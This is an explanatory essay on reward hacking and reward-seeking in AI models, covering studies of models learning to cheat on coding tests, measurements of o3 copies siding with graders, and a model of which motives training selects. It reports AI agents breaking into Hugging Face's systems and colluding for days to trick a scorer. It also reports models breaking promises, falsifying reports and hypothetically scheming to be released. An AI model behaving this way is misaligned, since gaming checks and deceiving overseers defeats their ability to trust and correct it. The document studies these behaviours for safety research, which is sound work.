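In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that they had trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, including on tasks built quite differently from the training ones, and both sought reward more often than before. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither model developed the extreme misconduct that Anthropic had reported. A study by OpenAI researchers, quoted in a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, also found no sign that a model took on a villainous persona when it misbehaved.

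Learning to cheat doesn't always lead a model into wider misconduct. A model whose cheating carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task has learned more than a single trick, though it could still have learned just a broad habit of looking for loopholes. Whether wider misconduct follows seems to depend heavily on how the model learns about the cheats and how it interprets them.

It may also be possible to stop models from learning to cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with two ways of penalising detected cheats in a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The best methods let the model perform about as well as one trained without any opportunity to cheat. However, penalties can act only on detected cheating, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies, including inoculation, can hide bad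 behaviour until something in the context triggers it.

Cheating has also caused harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined their behaviour for the evaluation organisation METR. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the evaluation and then worked together for days to trick its scorer into accepting their cheats.

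An AI system might try to trick its scorer because it wants reward, because it wants to succeed at the task as the scorer defines success, or because it has developed a habit of exploiting tests. METR has called for wider investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. If researchers found the responsible runs, they could see which actions had earned reward and retrain a copy of the system without those runs.

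### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

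Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt works badly, because a capable model may recognise a test. In one run, a model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Højmark and colleagues instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version, OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in code, while the company's leadership favours double ones. A second copy of the model got documents with these preferences reversed.

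The documents need to say that the grader's preferences differ from someone else's. If a model learns only that the grader likes single quotes, it may infer that users like them too and switch to single quotes to please the users. The documents also never describe an AI adapting to anyone's preferences, because the model might imitate that behavior.

The measure is the gap in log-odds,

gap = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)],

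where p is how often the model does something when it believes the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and q is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four saved copies from the reward training of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. This training aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early copies to the late ones. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another, so the late copies hadn't just become better at following whatever authority the documents described.

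In a second experiment, on honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but couldn't finish its coding task without it.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The early copy's odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, while the late copy's odds rose by a factor of about 68. Before it saw any documents, the late copy had broken its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents mainly changed its behaviour when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. A task in which the model could falsify a report to regulators gave a similar result.

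These results suggest that the late copies learned something more general about finding out what the grader rewards and doing it. A narrow habit of editing tests can't explain the results, because it wouldn't affect which quotation marks a model uses. A desire to pass tests doesn't explain them well either, since a program runs the same with either kind. The results count against the idea that training leaves only attachments to particular things that accompanied reward.

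It is harder to tell whether the late copy is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, one that would give up the task for reward. The 87% result doesn't show this, because breaking the promise brought both the finished task and the expected reward. The 9% result is stronger evidence, because the late copy usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. But the model might also value keeping promises in itself, so the test is still imperfect.

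Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking differently. They count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The late copy could meet this definition without disproving Turner's prediction, because disproving it would also require the copy to try to influence the reward signal itself.

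To test their method on models with known motives, the researchers trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right motive. The exception was the copy trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome an existing lean in that direction.

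They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. None of the documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned. Learning to cheat on tests can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

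The main evidence of growth over time comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on false documents might have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't notice. The copies of o3 had no safety training, so they show what rewarding ability can do on its own, but not how a released model behaves.

Developers have found related signs in models they released. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which a reader of the study quotes, describes an attempt to suppress this kind of awareness. This lowered the model's reward in training, but it mostly changed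 style and presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misconduct. In those tests at least, the model's good behaviour didn't depend on believing that a grader was watching.

### Which motives training can select

We can predict an AI's motives by asking which ones training would favour. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that a pattern of thought gains influence in an AI if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. Any pattern of thought that reliably leads to a high total will gain influence, whether or not it involves wanting a high total.

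Three kinds of motive could earn equally high reward in this example. The first aims at reward, or at something closely tied to the motive's own continued influence over the AI. The second is scheming, where the AI wants something in the distant future, such as a great many paperclips, and behaves well in training so that developers will release it. The third is a kludge, a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests, pleasing the judge and closing brackets, that together earn the same reward.

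The kludge is a lot like a set of shards, and Turner and Pope in effect describe most people as kludges. The model is compatible with their account, but in the model the outcome depends on how varied training is. As in *Physics of RL*, variety favours a general motive such as seeking reward, because a kludge needs a separate motive for each kind of situation. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few narrow motives may be enough.

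Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds a person started with. A very simplified version is

odds after training = odds before × e^(R₁ − R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ measure how much reward each of two motives earns over the whole of training. Suppose a kludge starts out nine times as likely as a reward-seeking motive. If both earn the same, it stays nine times as likely, however long training lasts. If the reward-seeking motive earns 3 units more, its odds rise by a factor of about 20, and its probability goes from 10% to 69%.

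When different motives earn equal reward, the outcome therefore depends on their starting odds, which pretraining strongly affects. Other influences on those odds conflict. A single general motive might be simpler for a network to store than a long list of narrow ones, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Narrow motives might be quicker to act on, which favours the kludge. There are also many more possible distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which some people think makes scheming more likely. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against one another, so the model is more useful for organising the possibilities than for choosing between them.

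Mallen and Shlegeris's model can also fail when the order of events matters. An AI that tries a cheat early in training and gets caught may never try cheating again, even if a subtler cheat would have earned more reward. Turner relies on something like this when he argues that people don't try drugs that would change what they care about. Mallen and Shlegeris find such dependence on history somewhat plausible, and accept that their model wouldn't help much if the dependence is strong.

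A reward-trained AI might wirehead in the human sense if it came to care about internal signals that training had tied to success, somewhat as people care about feeling happy. It would usually behave like an AI that wants to succeed, but it would plug itself into Nozick's experience machine if it could.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, explains why the differences matter after training. A capable AI that wants reward would have reason to look for new ways to get it, including ways that take control from people. An AI with a collection of narrow habits would be less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training.

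The follow-up also compares AIs with people. Natural selection favoured curiosity, a desire for status and a willingness to take risks in at least some human ancestors, and people who differ in these traits now lead very different lives. But culture explains a great deal of what people want, and the follow-up suggests that AI motives may also change as systems gain memory, communicate with one another and think about their own goals. The original model leaves most of this out. If reflection and culture have more influence than reward, an AI's motives at the end of training will be a poor guide to what it wants a year later.

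### Experiments that would separate the motives

Turner still thinks that nearly all the cheating developers have observed consists of finding unintended ways to do well at a task, which his argument never ruled out. He is also cautious about what to infer when models mention reward in their reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying the way AIs talk in stories, pursuing reward as a way to get something else, or pursuing it for its own sake.

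Changing one thing at a time would help to separate the three explanations of an edited test.

| What researchers change | If the model wants reward | If it wants the tests to pass | If it has a habit of editing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests no longer affect its reward | It stops editing them | It keeps editing them | It keeps editing them |
| The usual edit no longer makes the tests pass | It looks for another way, if passing still brings reward | It looks for another way | It makes the usual edit anyway |
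| A new task has no tests, but its grader has an obvious flaw | It exploits the flaw | It has no special reason to exploit the flaw | It does the task normally |
| It can raise its stored reward without doing the task | It raises it | It leaves the number alone | It leaves the number alone |

These predictions apply only if the model believes what the researchers tell it. Højmark and colleagues' documents are one way to create that belief, and could be adapted to the first change in the table. But Højmark and colleagues doubt the method will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

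A model might also cheat because it misunderstands what developers want. Suppose it tries to do as they wish, but a faulty test lowers its reward whenever it writes an honest program. Training might then lead it to believe that the developers like cheating. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that such a model should stop once the developers convince it that they don't, while a model that pursues reward would stop only if the reward changed too. This is worth testing because Anthropic's result with permission to cheat suggests that how a model interprets its instructions can matter as much as what it does.

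In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers would test directly for a desire for reward by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. A schemer will probably refuse, because it wants to be released with its plans intact. A well-behaved model would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't distinguish between the two.

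If an AI tampered with its reward signal, that alone wouldn't show that it wanted reward. Pope suggested in a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target* that an AI would probably want to control its reward button to stop others from changing its values, which he classed as seeking power rather than reward. Researchers could tell these motives apart by letting the AI either lock the button, as it would to protect its values, or press it, as it would to get reward.

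Some readers of Turner's arguments doubt that the distinction matters much in practice. One thinks that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and that this could become dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward. Another reader replied that the distinction does affect priorities, because developers who expected an AI to pursue the reward signal itself would put more effort into securing the reward system and worry less about the AI picking up some other goal.

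The distinction is also unclear in some cases. When developers asked one AI to make a program run faster, it changed the timer to always show zero. The timer is separate from the reward function, but the reward function depends on its reading. One suggestion is to map the causal chain from the program, through the timer and the reward function, to the stored reward, and identify where the AI intervened. In nearly all known cases, the AI intervened at a point before the reward function, as Turner would expect, but models have also had far fewer chances to reach the later parts of the chain.

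Byrnes would probably not consider any of these results decisive for the kind of AI that worries him, because every model involved learned from human text first. They can still test part of his view. If chatbots behave well because of imitation, their good behaviour should weaken as reward plays a larger part in training, unless developers add something to preserve it. The copies of o3 changed in that direction, though safety training might have prevented the change.

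An experiment closer to a human childhood would use a model that had never read about AI or reward. Turner separately predicts that even if reward training someday produces a reward optimizer, nobody will show that this happens without the influence of stories about AIs that chase reward. Developers could test this by removing material about AI and reward from the pretraining data, but they would have to cut a great deal of science fiction, news and computer science, and the model might still work out from its tasks that something was scoring it.
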